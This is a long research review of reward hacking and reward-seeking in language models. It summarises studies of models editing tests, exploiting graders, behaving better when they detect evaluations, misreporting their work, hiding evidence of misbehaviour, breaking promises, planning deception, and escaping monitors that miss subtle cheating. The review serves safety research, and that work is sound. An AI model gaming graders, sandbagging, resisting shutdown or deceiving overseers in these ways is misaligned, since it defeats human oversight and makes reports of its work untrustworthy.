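Models cheated slightly more when they could submit several times and see which tests had failed. On large programs with contradictory tests, this raised the rate across the models from 33% to 38%. Hiding the tests cut successful cheating almost to zero, but it also made models worse at the original, solvable tasks, because they use the tests for honest work as well.

Training a model to cheat on harmless tasks can also change its other behaviour. Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *School of Reward Hacks*, trained models on about a thousand examples in which an assistant satisfied a scoring rule in a way that defeated its purpose. The tasks were minor, such as writing a poem or a simple function. Afterwards, the models exploited scoring rules in new settings and preferred less knowledgeable graders. One of the models, GPT-4.1, also gave harmful advice and tried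 to avoid being shut down, though the examples included neither behaviour.

Learning a narrow trick would not explain a preference for ignorant graders, so the examples apparently taught something more general. But the models learned by imitating written examples, so the study is weak evidence about what RL on ordinary tests teaches. A study by Anthropic later in 2025 found that learning to cheat during RL had similarly broad effects on a model's behavior.

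*Reward Hacking Benchmark* offers more direct evidence about RL. It gives agents multi-step tasks in which they could skip a check, infer an answer from nearby information or tamper with the evaluation. Among 13 models, exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek had used RL to train to reason. The related model DeepSeek-V3 cheated much less on the same tasks. RL can therefore encourage cheating, but Sonnet 4.5's result suggests that it doesn't always, since Anthropic also uses RL.

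### Telling models not to cheat

If confusion caused most cheating, clear instructions should nearly end it. Zhong and colleagues tried this on tasks with contradictory tests. Their loosest instruction asked for a function that met the requirements and passed all tests, which is impossible and could be confusing. Removing the mention of passing tests made little difference on short problems, where GPT-5 and o3 still cheated more than 85% of the time. The strictest instruction told the models to stop and explain if they found a flawed test.

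*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested the effect of instructions on 22 models, using 23 cybersecurity tasks. In each task, a model had to break into a practice system and find a hidden string of characters. Getting the string any other way, such as from a published solution, counted as cheating.

| Models and tasks | Cheating with the looser instruction | With the strictest instruction |
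|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, short programming problems | 92% | 1% |
| o3, short programming problems | Over 85% | 33% |
| GPT-5, large programs | 66% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, large programs | 55% | 50% |
| 22 models, cybersecurity tasks | 33.0% | 8.5% |

Confusion could explain GPT-5's cheating on short problems, since it almost stopped when given an instruction. On large programs, it still cheated more than half the time under a similar instruction. GPT-5 could evidently understand the instruction, but it may have lost track of it during longer work.

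Letting models end the task by submitting a request for human help helped some of them more. GPT-5's rate on large programs fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but the option did much less for Claude Opus 4.1. GPT-5 had already been told to stop when it found a flaw, so a practical way of stopping seems to have mattered more than further explanation. The large drops are hard to reconcile with a strong aim to pass by any means, at least when asking for help is an accepted way to finish.

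In the cybersecurity study, the strictest instruction listed forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Eight of the 22 models still passed tests by cheating, and four cheated more under some of the instructions than without them. Cheating also shifted from web searches to probing the system that ran the test. A model with only one way of cheating would not switch methods like this, but the shift is an average across models and does not show how any one of them changed.

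Kouremetis also checked how much such cheating inflates test scores. Without an instruction against cheating, models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% honestly. A training process that rewarded every pass would have given more than a third of its rewards for cheating. Earlier audits of similar tests found far less cheating; one by NIST found it in 0.3% of logs.

Developers cannot list every cheat, so an instruction that forbids specific ones may leave others open. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) therefore plants detectable shortcuts in terminal tasks and varies how much the instructions reveal about them. Researchers can then test whether a general warning also works against a cheat that nobody anticipated.

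Other agents' behaviour can undermine instructions too. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), 33% of agents cheated after learning that work that passed the visible tests would be accepted. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% did. Some may have concluded that cheating was allowed. But most agents also copied a cheat labelled as rejected. An agent that aimed only to pass or to earn reward would have had little reason to do that, so imitation probably played a part.

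Besides copying one solution, the agents apparently learned a more general lesson about how to complete such tasks. Among those that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated again on a new problem with no earlier work to look at, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

### Rates in 2026

By mid-2026, cheating was frequent enough to make some measurements of ability almost meaningless. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks of different lengths and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software, though it did not publish the rate. The model had looked for information about hidden tests and, in one task, extracted hidden code that described the expected answer.

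METR measures a model's ability by its "time horizon", the human working time required for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was about 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours when it discarded the cheating attempts, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. A training process that cannot detect the cheating also counts it as success, and so rewards it.

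The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in July that every model it tested for cheating had attempted it. The models did not reliably report it when asked and often did not reason about it in writing. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, lists how often models tried to cheat on AISI's cybersecurity tasks: 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 attempts), 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. The rate did not clearly decline from one OpenAI model to the next.

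In one of AISI's tests, a mistake in the set-up made the task impossible. The model kept trying and eventually ran code that contacted an internet service outside AISI's systems, which set off a security alert but did no damage. AISI cautions that such behaviour does not imply a human-like intention to deceive. It thinks the behaviour depends heavily on how developers train a model, as well as on the model's ability.

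More recent models do much better on the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a test by the security company Gray Swan. It compares 20 models by how often they cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios use 11 environments and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. Gray Swan counts crossing boundaries as cheating, as well as exploiting a score. For example, an agent that had to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was using.

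The Ukrainian news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026) adds results for Claude and Grok and says that OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
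| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash's average cheating rate of 62.8% means it cheated in at least 16 of the 25 scenarios, so a single narrow trick probably doesn't explain the result. GPT-6.2 Astra's average of 0.8% could come from cheating in a fifth of the runs of one scenario and never in the other 24.

Gray Swan's figures compare models and do not measure a trend. They also can't be combined with AISI's to show that OpenAI cut cheating from 12.6% to 0.8% in a few months, because the tasks and definitions differ. Still, several of the newest models rarely cheat on a varied set of tasks on which other current models cheat more than half the time. Some developers have evidently found ways to reduce the behaviour these tests measure.

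### Better goals or better knowledge of what is checked

The low rates could mean that the newest models care more about doing what users want, or that they have become better at recognising when someone is checking for cheating. A model that aims to pass tests has a reason to behave honestly in a test for cheating.

The two readings predict different behaviour. A model with better goals should also be honest when it thinks nobody is checking, and when a task has a flaw its designers overlooked. A model that has learned more about what is checked should improve mainly where it can recognise a test.

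Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers cannot train on them, which rules out the simplest form of the second reading. A model could still recognise a new test by its style. OpenAI says that its newer models can often detect when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Such a model may behave as evaluators expect during a test but differently in daily use.

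The most direct evidence comes from *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), which used a "honeypot", a task with a deliberate opportunity to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs. When peralice added one sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same sentence lowered the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%.

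Fable 5.2 therefore cheated less than its predecessor even without the sentence, which is consistent with its having better goals. But in some of those runs it may have recognised the honeypot without the sentence's help. The sentence did not forbid anything, but a model that wanted to do the right thing could have taken it as a hint that shortcuts were unwelcome. Such a model would have been confused, in a sense, because it would have thought shortcuts were acceptable until it read the sentence.

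Two further observations make the innocent explanation less likely. On peralice's wider benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%. In some of its cheating runs, Fable 5.2 misreported the numbers in its own code, and the difference was large enough to change what its solution did. Its account was so convincing that peralice at first blamed the cheat-detection software.

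peralice also gave Fable 5.2 a task from another benchmark with flaws that were not meant as bait. The model cheated there, by moving work outside the part that the scorer measured and fitting its program to the evaluation data. From these results, peralice concludes tentatively that Fable 5.2 lies, overclaims and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5. The whole investigation took a couple of days and covered few tasks, so it cannot establish how much of the improvement comes from recognising tests. It does show that a low rate on honeypots can coexist with cheating elsewhere.

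Cheating can also be hard to detect. In experiments by Zhong and colleagues, AI monitors caught 86–89% of cheating on short problems but only 42–65% on large programs. If models move from crude cheats to subtle ones, the measured rate of cheating can fall faster than the true rate.

In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR found the model's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. If later models showed much less of it, METR would worry that they had learned to evade detection. In some of the incidents OpenAI shared with METR, the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. According to Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery*, an internal OpenAI model also ignored an instruction to use certain software and added code to erase the evidence. In a separate test, an Anthropic agent used a loophole after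 being explicitly told not to cheat.

Fable 5.2's low rate is probably due in part to knowledge of what is checked. Gray Swan's figures alone are not enough to tell how far this is also true of GPT-6.2 Astra. It would help to repeat peralice's comparison on that model and measure how often it cheats in ordinary work. OpenAI already monitors its models during internal use, where there may be fewer signs of a test. METR thinks outside evaluators would need deep access to a company's internal systems to check whether models are evading such monitoring.

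## Following the grader instead of the user or developer

A model that behaves better when it suspects it is being tested may be reward-seeking. Such a model responds to whoever is scoring it, so it doesn't have to care about approval, looking correct or passing tests for their own sake.

More varied training tasks can reduce the reward for following a nearby concept such as "passes the tests", but not for following "what the grader rewards", because a model that correctly predicts its grader earns full reward on any task developers add.

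### Reward-seeking and reward hacking

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research (2026) define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader can be a reward model in training, the scorer of a test or a monitor during use. The degree can vary with the setting, so a model might be guided by users' satisfaction in ordinary chat but think about graders in coding tasks that resemble its training.

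Reward hacking is a kind of behaviour, while reward-seeking is a reason for behaviour, so a model can have either without the other. An AI that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners hacked its reward by circling endlessly and crashing into targets for points instead of finishing the race, but it had no notion of a grader. A coding model that always marks difficult tests as "skip" may also be acting out of habit, without considering a grader. A reward-seeking model whose work goes to a careful reviewer, however, has good reason to do the job properly.

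### Whether reward becomes a goal

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that a model trained with reward will not necessarily come to want reward. In Turner's view, reward strengthens the computations that led to it, and these need not be about reward.

Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's network is processing the rubbish and the bin when the reward arrives, so each press strengthens its tendency to recognise rubbish and pick it up. If the robot later finds out about the button, it has no particular reason to press it, because training never strengthened a plan to get the button pressed. It may even have a reason to leave the button alone, since pressing it would reinforce button-pressing and make the robot care less about rubbish.

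The usual reply is that training selects for models that get a lot of reward, so it should produce models that aim for reward. Turner answers that evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet few people have that as their main aim. Selecting for reward also selects just as strongly for anything that reliably comes with it. If the robot gets reward only when it bins rubbish, training that favours reward also favours binning rubbish.

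Turner accepted that some agents might value reward a little, as some people seem to value pleasure for itself. The argument is also weaker for language models than for the robot, which starts out with no thoughts about reward. A language model has already been trained on text about graders, unit tests and RL before its own RL begins. If the thought "the tests probably check rounding" comes just before a high-scoring action, the update can strengthen it like any other thought. Turner acknowledged in 2025 that the original argument had not accounted for this, and that experiments are needed to find out whether it happens.

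### Other things a model might want instead

A model that could come to want reward could also come to want something close to it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, by Mallen, describes three such motives. A model might want a high reward on the current "episode", meaning all the actions that share a reward with the present one. It might want a high "return" on the present action alone, which is the sum of the rewards that follow it, with later ones usually counting for less. Or it might want influence in deployment, meaning to be the model, or the tendency within a model, that developers keep and use.

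In training, these motives can look the same as each other and as concern for the task. Developers usually give a language model a single reward at the end of a task, in which case the return on each action is just that reward. The differences matter more when no grader is present:

| What the model wants | Likely behaviour when no grader is present |
|---|---|
| The task itself, such as accurate invoices | Still tries to produce accurate invoices |
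| Reward on the episode | Hard to predict, though it may act as if it were still in training |
| Return on the action | Equally hard to predict |
| Influence in deployment | Does whatever will get it kept, even at the cost of reward |

Under Turner's thesis, we would expect the first row if training had strengthened the right computations. If it had strengthened a bad habit instead, the model would continue that habit.

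Mallen considers the second case ambiguous, because a model that wants only reward has nothing to aim for when it sees no reward in its situation. It might behave well in case it is still in training, and developers could make this true by continuing to train it during use. Højmark and colleagues add that a model may please its grader only as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. Such a model would have no reason to keep pleasing graders once they could no longer affect what it cares about. Their definition of reward-seeking includes both kinds of model, since both follow the grader while it is present.

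### What models write about their graders

Models' written reasoning provides some evidence. In March 2026, OpenAI published a study by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya of "metagaming", which is when a model reasons about feedback or oversight that is not part of the scenario it is in. They examined checkpoints from one stretch of the RL that produced o3, before any safety training.

Metagaming increased during this stretch in both alignment tests and hard engineering tasks. In the alignment tests, the share of samples in which the model explicitly suspected an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, though it had not trained on such tasks. In the engineering tasks, that share stayed at zero. Longer reasoning does not explain the increase in metagaming, which also rose steadily in a test where the amount of reasoning hardly changed. The model also developed its own terms for whatever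 might be judging it, such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator".

More metagaming did not mean better or worse behaviour. In one test, the model filled in a private survey and then had to give a safety board a copy, which it could falsify. It reasoned more about oversight as training went on, but its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it started. A model can also think about its grader and then ignore the grader when it acts, so metagaming is not the same as reward-seeking.

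Alignment training had mixed effects. On an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only slightly, from 62.1% of samples at the end of this RL to 58.3% in the released o3. In a test that gave the model a reason to underperform deliberately, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions from 1.7% to 10.8%. In a third test, which pressured the model to falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misaligned actions from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether this last result meant that o3 had learned to be honest for good reasons or that it had stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight.

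*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a follow-up, reduced the conflict to the choice of a single number. The user asked for an even number, while a stray field in the prompt indicated that an odd one would earn reward. The model followed the field more often late in RL than early on. It did the same when the field was named "score" or "grade", but not when it was named "cost" or "loss", so it was not just copying any hint in the prompt.

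The late checkpoint sometimes followed the hint even when told explicitly that doing so was misaligned and unwanted, so confusion about the request doesn't fully explain its behavior either. When warned that a human would review its reasoning, it often concluded that the warning was a bluff. The released o3 followed the hint less often.

Commenters on the follow-up disagreed about the motive. One thought the model wanted something close to reward on the episode, because a schemer, or a model that wanted influence in deployment, would not reveal itself for such a small prize. One of the researchers replied that the model often reasoned that nobody would catch it, or that the developers secretly wanted the odd number. A schemer could reason that way too. The researcher concluded that "we can't tell what it is".

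### Giving two copies opposite beliefs

A model's written reasoning doesn't always reveal whether it is following the grader, because the model can act on a belief about the grader without mentioning it. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two of the o3 checkpoints wrote about the grader in 30–32% of runs but took actions aimed at it in 39–42%. Ordinary behaviour is even less informative, since the same actions usually satisfy both the grader and the developers.

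Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what a model believes about its grader and measured how much its behaviour changed. They did not want to put the belief in the prompt, because a model might doubt it or take it as a sign of a test. When they tried putting it in GPT-5.5's prompt, the model followed the grader over two rival authorities by 19 and 40 percentage points. After they added a short tag hinting at a hidden test, it went slightly against the grader in both comparisons.

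Instead, they used synthetic document finetuning. They described an imaginary world in which, say, OpenAI's grader rewards a certain style of code. An AI turned the description into about 4,600 documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. The model then trained on these as it had on ordinary text in pretraining. The documents described what the grader rewards but not how AI models respond, because a model could simply have imitated those responses.

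According to Højmark and colleagues, Samuel Marks and others had used the technique similarly in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Marks and his colleagues gave models beliefs about what reward models score highly, and the models then acted on those beliefs.

Changing only a model's belief about the grader turned out not to work as a test for reward-seeking. If the model starts writing code in the style that the grader supposedly rewards, it may be seeking reward, but it may also have concluded that users want that style. Højmark and colleagues saw this kind of inference in early experiments, where a model loyal to OpenAI's leadership read documents about an invented EU law on coding style, decided that the leadership must support the law, and followed it. Behaviour shifted by about the same amount whichever authority the documents described. In a shorter account, *Measuring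 Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), they add that the documents might also change behaviour just by bringing a style to mind.

To solve this, they set the grader against a rival and trained two copies of the model on opposite accounts. One style they used was the list comprehension, a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python. The alternative is a loop, which adds items one at a time.

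| | Copy A | Copy B |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards | Comprehensions | Loops |
| Users prefer | Loops | Comprehensions |
| A model that follows the grader writes | Comprehensions | Loops |
| A model that follows users writes | Loops | Comprehensions |

Both copies read equal amounts about comprehensions and loops, so mere exposure to a style would affect them equally. Neither style makes the code better, so a model has little reason to prefer one except to please someone.

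The measure is the difference between the copies in how often they use comprehensions. Højmark and colleagues mostly express it in log-odds. If A and B are the two copies' rates:

log-odds gap = ln(A / (1 − A)) − ln(B / (1 − B))

A positive gap means the model follows the grader. Rates of 90% and 50% give a gap of 2.2, and rates of 99% and 90% give 2.4. A nine-point difference near 100% therefore counts about as much as a forty-point difference nearer the middle, which is reasonable because an already high rate has little room to rise. To avoid infinite values at 0% and 100%, the researchers add one imaginary run of each kind before calculating the rates.

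### Models with known loyalties

To check the method on models with known loyalties, Højmark and colleagues trained one version of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to please the grader, another to please the user and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. The training examples came from tasks in which these parties wanted different things, and the tasks did not involve the coding styles used in the later measurement. When asked directly whom they prioritized, the grader-loyal model named the grader 99% of the time, the leadership-loyal model named the leadership 94% of the time, and the user-loyal model named users 82% of the time.

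On short Python tasks, the measurement identified all three loyalties. For example, the grader-loyal model had one copy in which the grader wanted comprehensions and users wanted loops, and another in which these preferences were reversed. The two copies' use of comprehensions differed by 81 points. On three other coding tests, the method also worked for the grader-loyal and leadership-loyal models, but the user-loyal model appeared to slightly favour the grader over users.

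Højmark and colleagues attribute the error to the user-loyal model rather than the method. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader, and OpenAI had trained it to rank company policy above users' requests, so training for user loyalty had to overcome both tendencies. More varied training data reduced the error during development. Training for user loyalty also moved the gap towards users on all four tests, though not always far enough.

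This defence is plausible, but a method with a built-in bias towards the grader would have given the same result. For example, a model writing code may recall documents about code graders more easily than documents about users. A single positive gap is therefore weak evidence that a model prefers its grader. Changes in the gap from one version of a model to the next are more informative, because a constant bias cancels out.

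### o3 in the course of RL

Højmark and colleagues then measured four checkpoints from the same RL run that the metagaming study had examined. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three coding styles, six pairs of authorities and both directions, and tested the copies on 14 coding tasks. The authorities were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and the invented EU law, which served as a control because a model should care little about it.

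On average, the late checkpoint followed the grader more than the early one did, whichever other authority the grader conflicted with. Gaps between the other authorities changed much less. RL had therefore made the model more responsive to the grader in particular, rather than to authorities in general. The increase was clearest on short Python tasks and a test of promise-keeping. It was small or uncertain on some other tasks, and on one based on ethical dilemmas, the grader's advantage over users probably shrank.

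Writing loops to please a grader is harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. One copy of the model learned from its documents that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other copy learned the reverse. Each then had to complete a coding task that required a restricted editing tool. To get the access it needed, it had to promise a supervisor never to use the tool.

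| o3 checkpoint | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | about 0.75 |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | about 4.2 |

The odds of a broken promise were higher when the model believed that the grader rewards completion, by a factor of about 2 at the early checkpoint and about 68 at the late one. In a second test, where the model could falsify reports to a regulator, the gap was also small early in RL and large late in RL.

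In one run, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a serious failure. It then considered how a grader would mark an honest admission that the task was impossible, concluded that the tests would fail, and planned "explicit deception". Højmark and colleagues chose this example because it was striking, so it does not show how often the model reasoned this way.

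The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before it read any of the documents as it did once it believed that the grader rewards completion, so the documents did not turn an honest model into a dishonest one. Believing that the grader rewards honesty did change its behaviour. In an ordinary test, the copy that kept its promise 91% of the time would have looked fairly trustworthy, although its honesty depended on that belief.

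Turner's original thesis does not fit this checkpoint well, because the model's choices depended heavily on what it thought the grader rewards. But Turner's account of how reward works can explain the result. The model already knew about graders when RL began, and thinking about them often preceded a high score, so RL could have strengthened the habit. The experiment does not show that reward had become the model's main goal, or that the model wanted reward for its own sake.

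### Models that learned to cheat

Cheating rates alone are not enough to tell whether a model has learned a narrow trick or a general concern with reward. Højmark and colleagues had a chance to distinguish the two when Redwood Research gave them two models it had trained, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model. Redwood had trained both on coding tasks, rewarding any solution that passed the unit tests, and both learned to cheat by editing the test files.

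False beliefs about which coding style the grader likes affected the trained models much more than the original models, which should not have happened if they had learned only that trick. On short Python tasks, the average margin by which the models favored the grader's supposed preference over the three alternatives rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. Redwood already had the impression that gpt-oss-120b had started seeking reward faster and more openly, which fits its larger increase.

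The documents never mentioned test files, so the models had apparently learned something general about satisfying graders. Kimi's result is harder to interpret because its gaps were small or negative on the promise-keeping test, and the documents were about OpenAI, which did not develop Kimi.

### Doubts about the measurement

The evidence that RL increases reward-seeking comes from a single RL run of one family of models, and mostly from short, simple programming tasks. Højmark and colleagues also had to revise their documents and training recipe extensively before the method gave reliable results. If the method finds no reward-seeking in a new model, developers will not know whether there is none or the recipe needs more work.

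Their reasons for preferring the method are partly circular. They expected reward-seeking to grow during RL, and this method's results matched that expectation. When they stated the grader's preference in the prompt instead, the late checkpoint did not consistently follow it more than the early one did, and they took this mismatch as one sign that prompts are unreliable. They also had independent reasons. The late checkpoint metagamed more on these tasks and was generally worse at following instructions in prompts, which would shrink its gap whatever its motives.

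Training on documents may also change more than the intended belief. For example, the gpt-oss-120b that had learned in RL to cheat by editing test files did so in only 2% of runs after training on the documents, no more than the original model. But it still cheated by writing code that gave a special answer to an impossible test, and it passed that test in 39% of runs, compared with 16% for the original model. Højmark and colleagues did not compare models before and after document training on a wide range of unrelated tasks.

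When the o3 checkpoints mentioned the documents in their reasoning, they almost always recalled what the grader wants and hardly ever what users or the leadership want. This is a further problem because a model that has forgotten the users' preference may assume that they agree with the grader, and the two-sided design was supposed to remove that confusion. But remembering the grader best may itself be a sign of reward-seeking, since each of the three models with a known loyalty also had the best recall of the authority it served.

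The late checkpoint also mentioned the documents more often than the early one. To check whether this explained the larger gap, the researchers kept only runs where the model correctly recalled an authority's preference. The gap still grew with high probability, but on the ten tasks they had added to their original four, at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's runs passed this filter. They also ruled out longer reasoning and the use of log-odds as explanations. They have not tested whether the late checkpoint, as a better programmer, simply gives more weight to anything related to code. A good test would be to make the grader's preference conflict with Python's official style guide.

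### Grader awareness in Claude

Anthropic studied the question by examining a model's internals. Its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a report on the models' abilities and risks, describes "grader awareness" in a related version of the model. This version differed from the released one in important ways, so the results may not carry over exactly.

The researchers used a natural language autoencoder, which translates a network's internal activity into short descriptions, at 50 random points in each coding session from training. Another Claude model then judged whether the descriptions indicated awareness of a grader. Most of this awareness was "nominal", meaning the model seemed only to register that someone would grade its work, but some was "exploitative", meaning it seemed to consider how to satisfy the grader. The model almost never mentioned either kind in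 writing.

Exploitative awareness occurred almost only in training tasks whose graders Anthropic had classed as easier to exploit. In those tasks, both kinds of awareness became more common during training. The tool can invent details, so the researchers compared its results with a simpler measure, the difference in the network's activity between a sentence about an assistant writing code and the same sentence with a mention of grading. Sessions that the tool had flagged matched this difference more closely than other sessions did.

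To test whether awareness of grading affected behaviour, Anthropic also suppressed it. The researchers subtracted the "grading" direction from the network's activity, by a small enough amount that the quality of its output hardly suffered. The model then less often presented minor decisions as judgement calls, drew attention to its own good conduct, or announced that it was following the user's instructions. It also earned less reward for its behaviour, though its solutions to the tasks stayed much the same and the researchers saw no marked rise in misbehaviour.

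Some of the model's habits therefore depended on thoughts of a grader, but most of its work apparently did not. This is mildly reassuring, though it would be more so if Anthropic had measured other effects as carefully as the three habits. The statement that the solutions changed little rests on general observation.

The result also doesn't rule out what Højmark and colleagues found in o3. Suppressing a model's thoughts about a grader is different from changing its belief about what the grader rewards. A model that learned honesty because graders reward it might stay honest out of habit when it isn't thinking about them, but turn dishonest if it came to believe that they reward finished tasks instead. Nobody has published an experiment that gives a Claude model opposite beliefs about what the grader rewards.

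Anthropic found little grader awareness when its staff used the model for real coding work. Habits that depend on it should therefore be weaker in real use than in training. To test this, the researchers rewrote some training tasks to look more like real use. The three habits became less common and the reward fell, but grader awareness fell only modestly, so the model must also have been responding to other differences between training and use. Anthropic doesn't think the findings raise concerns about this model's alignment, but it recommends monitoring grader awareness because too much could affect how training carries over to real use. The researchers did not test whether strengthening the "grading" direction would make the model exploit its graders more.

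## Does pretraining favour the intended concept?

When Anthropic suppressed Claude's thoughts about a grader, a few habits weakened but most of its work stayed the same. Something else must guide that work, and the obvious candidate is what the model learned from human writing before RL began. People who expect models to learn the intended concept usually rely on this. Their case combines four claims:

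- Human writing is full of people who help, explain and tell the truth, so a pretrained model can easily act like one.
- Training finds simple, widely used concepts first, and honesty and helpfulness are among them.
- RL changes a pretrained model only a little, so the model keeps a human-like character.
- Models never try much of the misbehaviour that would earn reward, so training never reinforces it.

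Any of these claims could be true without the others. They also count more strongly against alien goals than against a rival concept such as approval, which is just as human as goodness.

### Whether the intended concepts are simple

According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, very different minds will arrive at roughly the same high-level concepts. *What Values May an AI Learn?* gives the example of trees, which an alien mind looking at our planet would probably also see as a natural group. Language models are especially likely to share our concepts because they learn from text written by people who use those concepts.

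Byrnes's *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* summarises a hopeful argument from Wentworth's *Alignment by Default* (2020). An AI could learn to want what people value, or the more complicated aim of predicting exactly how people produced its training data. The complicated aim fits the data better because it also accounts for people's mistakes. But if training favours simple solutions, perhaps because developers add noise, the AI may learn to want what people value.

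Byrnes doubts that the intended aim is the simpler one, and compares "don't be misleading" with "don't get caught being misleading". Both require a model of what the other person believes. When an AI is caught, the person gets visibly annoyed right away, so Byrnes expects it to learn the second rule first. If so, neither a preference for simple solutions nor stopping training early would help it learn the intended rule.

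"Do what the human wants" has the same problem. *What Values May an AI Learn?* points out that this concept refers to what people would like if they knew all the consequences of the AI's actions. Whether they will like a piece of text seems simpler to predict, and it is also a better predictor of the reward.

Byrnes argues that goodness feels simple to us because a short phrase like "human flourishing" stands for all of our moral reactions and reasoning. When we ask whether some strange future is an example of flourishing, we imagine it and notice whether it seems good. An AI without those reactions would have only a bundle of associations, which can conflict in unfamiliar cases. For example, talking an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of their faith fits some associations of flourishing and not others.

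Some biologists before 1966 made a related mistake when they believed that predators would evolve to restrain their breeding so as not to exhaust their prey. Michael Wade later selected for small populations of insects in the laboratory, and the adults evolved to eat eggs and larvae. *What Values May an AI Learn?* takes from an older essay by Yudkowsky the lesson that the solution we think of first may not be the one an optimisation process finds first.

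One reader of Byrnes's essay objected that much of our morality comes from culture rather than instinct. Until the 18th century, almost nobody objected to slavery, although many people saw slaves suffer every day. Wider compassion came partly from reasoning, and people now absorb it from others, as a language model could from text. The reader thinks Claude models already reason well about somewhat unfamiliar moral cases. Byrnes replied that the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it, so even the strange cases we give a model may resemble text it was trained on.

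The reader's objection is strong for current language models, which learned about deception from text before any grader reacted to their answers. But learning from text also weakens the argument from simplicity, because "gets approval" and "passes the exam" are short, common concepts that a model learns the same way. Simplicity is a good reason to doubt that a model will acquire a bizarre goal, but it gives little reason to expect the model to learn goodness rather than approval.

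### Belrose and Pope on counting arguments

Pessimists have sometimes argued from the number of possible goals. *counting arguments in ai safety* describes the general form of the argument, which is that if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* applies this to schemers, which behave well in training for the sake of some later aim. He argues that almost any long-term aim can give a model a reason to scheme, whereas a model that earns high reward without scheming needs a fairly specific aim. This means more of the possible models are schemers, so other things equal, we should expect training to produce one.

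Belrose and Pope, in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply with a parody. They consider a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers to each, so the number of functions that fit all the examples is 19,999 to the power of 99,999,008. Nearly all of them get most other sums wrong. By the same counting argument, the network should memorise its examples and fail on new ones, and larger networks should do worse because they can represent more bad functions. In practice, networks learn to add, and larger ones usually generalise better.

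Networks can learn the bad functions. Tom Goldstein and colleagues rewarded a network for failing on examples outside its training set, and it became nearly perfect on the training set but did no better than chance elsewhere. Ordinary training found a network with weights quite close to those of such networks, but it was right 98.5% of the time on new examples. Training therefore has a strong bias towards patterns that generalise.

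Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability when nothing favours one over another. The probabilities then depend on how one divides up the possibilities. For example, if the only options are "it happens" and "it doesn't", every event has a 50% chance.

This is a good reply to anyone who relies on counting alone. It is less reassuring about nearby concepts, because the labels in the addition example were correct. If a network learns from labels with systematic errors, like those of the careless invoice reviewer, generalising well includes reproducing those errors on new cases. This worry applies even when there are few possible goals, since the invoice example had only four candidates, all of them familiar.

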